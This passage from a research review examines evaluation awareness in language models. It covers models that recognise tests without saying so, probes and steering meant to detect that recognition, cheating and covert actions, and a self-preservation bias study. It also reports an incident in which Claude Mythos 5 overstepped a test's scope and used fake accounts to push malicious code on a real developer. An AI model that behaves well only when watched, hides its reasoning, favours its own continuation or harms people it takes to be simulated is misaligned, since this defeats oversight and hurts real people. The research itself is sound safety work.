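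The model in the top row may have learned to keep honest logs for the intended reasons, which would be an excellent result, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that they can't yet tell which. The bottom row shows that models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. A model may guess wrongly what the grader wants, or it may act badly for some other reason. Researchers therefore can't correct a score for test awareness by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher.

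A drop in stated awareness is ambiguous for the same reason. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned an evaluation in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. Being asked can prompt the thought, so 45.5% isn't the rate during the task. Still, the newer model's silence isn't evidence that it failed to recognise tests.

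Reading a model's activations might reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. To find out, Donnelly and colleagues needed a way to check, in each case, whether the model recognized that it was being tested. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 documents describing fictional models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it not to mention the sign or the evaluation in its reasoning.

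The sign closely tracked some cues. When a prompt identified the model as a member of the fictional family, it marked 99.7% of its answers to standard exam questions and 14.8% of its answers to messages taken from real conversations. It marked 5.0% of its answers to one set of harmful requests, but 94.3% when the prompt described the interaction as an evaluation.

The team then tested whether ten linear probes and two other kinds of tool could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. None did so reliably. This is discouraging, but it doesn't show that probes fail in general. To keep the tools from learning the meaning of the sign, the team fitted them to the original Qwen model and applied them to the retrained one, so some of the failure may come from shifts in the activations. The sign is also an imperfect label. In scenarios like the blackmail test, it appeared in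 0.4% of answers even when the model was told outright that this was an evaluation, so its absence there doesn't show that the model was unaware.

### Telling a model that it is in a test

The simplest way to vary a model's awareness of being tested is to add a sentence to the prompt. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and added a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

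The cheating rate fell from 53% in the older model to 7% in the newer one when the line about testing was present, but only from 57% to 34% when it was absent. Half of the improvement seen with the line therefore depended on it. The author calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and covers one environment.

Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its behaviour for reasons other than belief in the test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open-weight models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. Models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If belief in a test were what made these models careful, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance.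 Both statements may instead have warned the models that the answer mattered. The Fable experiment would need a matching statement that the model was in real use to exclude the same explanation.

Nayan and colleagues found a similar confusion in tests of whether models can recognise evaluations. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B distinguished evaluation transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.644. When the researchers used prompts whose format no longer revealed which were evaluations, its score fell to 0.491, slightly worse than guessing. It had been treating anything laid out like a benchmark as a test. A direction computed from benchmark questions and ordinary chats could have the same fault. Steering along it would then change how the model responds to formatting rather than how it interprets the situation.

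### Steering awareness up and down

Steering adds no words to the prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. In six open-weight models, this direction separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The two base models they examined already showed this separation. Fine-tuning on examples strengthened it, and later training stages barely changed the direction.

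A prompt's position along this direction barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, about the same as for random directions. Steering four of the models towards the evaluation side still made them mention tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way didn't reliably reduce such mentions, because at least 93.9% of each model's unsteered answers already scored zero.

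These experiments show that the direction can influence what a model writes about tests. Results so far differ on whether it also changes what the model does. Nayan and colleagues report that steering several layers of small Gemma models shifted their behaviour in three tasks, while random directions did not. Donnelly and colleagues describe earlier work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering altered safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the sign of the effect varied from model to model.

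The clearest case of awareness making little difference comes from editing models' reasoning. Knecht and colleagues, whose 2026 study Donnelly and colleagues summarise, inserted and removed statements about evaluation in the reasoning of open-weight models. This changed the models' answers only slightly, if at all. Similar edits to o3's reasoning did change its covert actions. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks both differed, but the o3 result evidently doesn't hold for language models in general.

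An edit that leaves behaviour unchanged is hard to interpret. Even if the sentence "this looks like a test" is deleted, later layers may still compute the same conclusion from the prompt. As with a failed ablation, the result means more if the same method changes behaviour in a comparison model. Hua and colleagues built such a model, whose behaviour depends on awareness of being tested. It adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) in evaluations but not in ordinary use, and steering it towards ordinary use made it add fewer hints. If the same method changes nothing in another model, awareness probably has less effect on that model's behaviour.

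A change in behaviour can also mislead, because strong steering damages models. Heidari and colleagues got empty answers from Qwen3-32B at some settings, so the controls used in studies of refusal are just as necessary here.

To measure how much of a trained improvement depends on awareness, researchers have to suppress awareness both before and after the training. Take o3's real results as the starting point and imagine two possible outcomes:

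| Rate of covert actions | Before training | After training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test (measured) | 13% | 0.4% | 12.6 points |
| Awareness suppressed, first invented outcome | 14% | 1% | 13 points |
| Awareness suppressed, second invented outcome | 14% | 9% | 5 points |

The first outcome means that training changed the behaviour itself, while in the second, more than half of the improvement disappears when the model stops recognising tests. Suppressing test awareness only in the trained model would show that it misbehaves more often than it seems to, but not how much it had improved. Suppressing awareness in both models assumes that the method works equally well in each, which may be false because training can shift the direction that the method relies on.

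### Tests that models now see through

The problem has grown since the anti-scheming experiment. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

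Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of a test in 96% of runs, though it was not necessarily sure in all of them. That leaves hardly any runs for comparison in which it didn't consider the possibility, and those few probably differ in other ways, such as being shorter or simpler.

Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model has worked out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any steps, whereas earlier models in the test could only solve problems that would take up to about six minutes. Newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. A model that can solve such problems without writing any steps could presumably also notice a test without writing that down, since noticing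 a test takes far less work.

Developers have begun to look inside models for signs that they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published account of Mythos 5.2. Investigators read the model's internal states during audits, and a judge model assessed whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of which way awareness shifted those choices, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because the audit results are too favourable if awareness made the model more careful in most of these transcripts, and may be too harsh if it led the model to treat the task as a harmless game.

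AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026. The experts disagreed on whether tests with staged temptations provide meaningful evidence, and on whether a model trained to be honest or transparent would remain so in real use.

Measuring inconsistency between answers can make a test harder to game, because no single answer looks wrong. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) had 23 models decide whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model decided twice on the same figures, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. Most models favoured whichever system they were playing in more than 40% of cases. GPT-5.2 did so in 61.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%.

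Claude Haiku 4.5 had the second-lowest rate, at 13.8%. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are also the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of its blackmail test, many of which concern an AI facing replacement. This narrow training may therefore have carried over to a new format on the same subject, even though it did little to improve behaviour in less similar situations. Other differences in Anthropic's training could equally explain the scores. The test also assigns the model a role, and a model that argues for its assigned side may just be following the prompt.

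### When a model wrongly believes that nothing is real

Most of the concern about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well only in tests, but a model's actions during a test can also harm people outside it. In a July 2026 incident, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one of these runs, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

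In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that nothing was real therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

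They recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The incident strongly supports this, because the people the model took to be simulated were real. If a model is willing to do harm whenever it judges a situation to be staged, it will do real harm when that judgment is wrong.

Newer models behaved better in the recreated tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The reason may be better training or a better ability to recognize tests.
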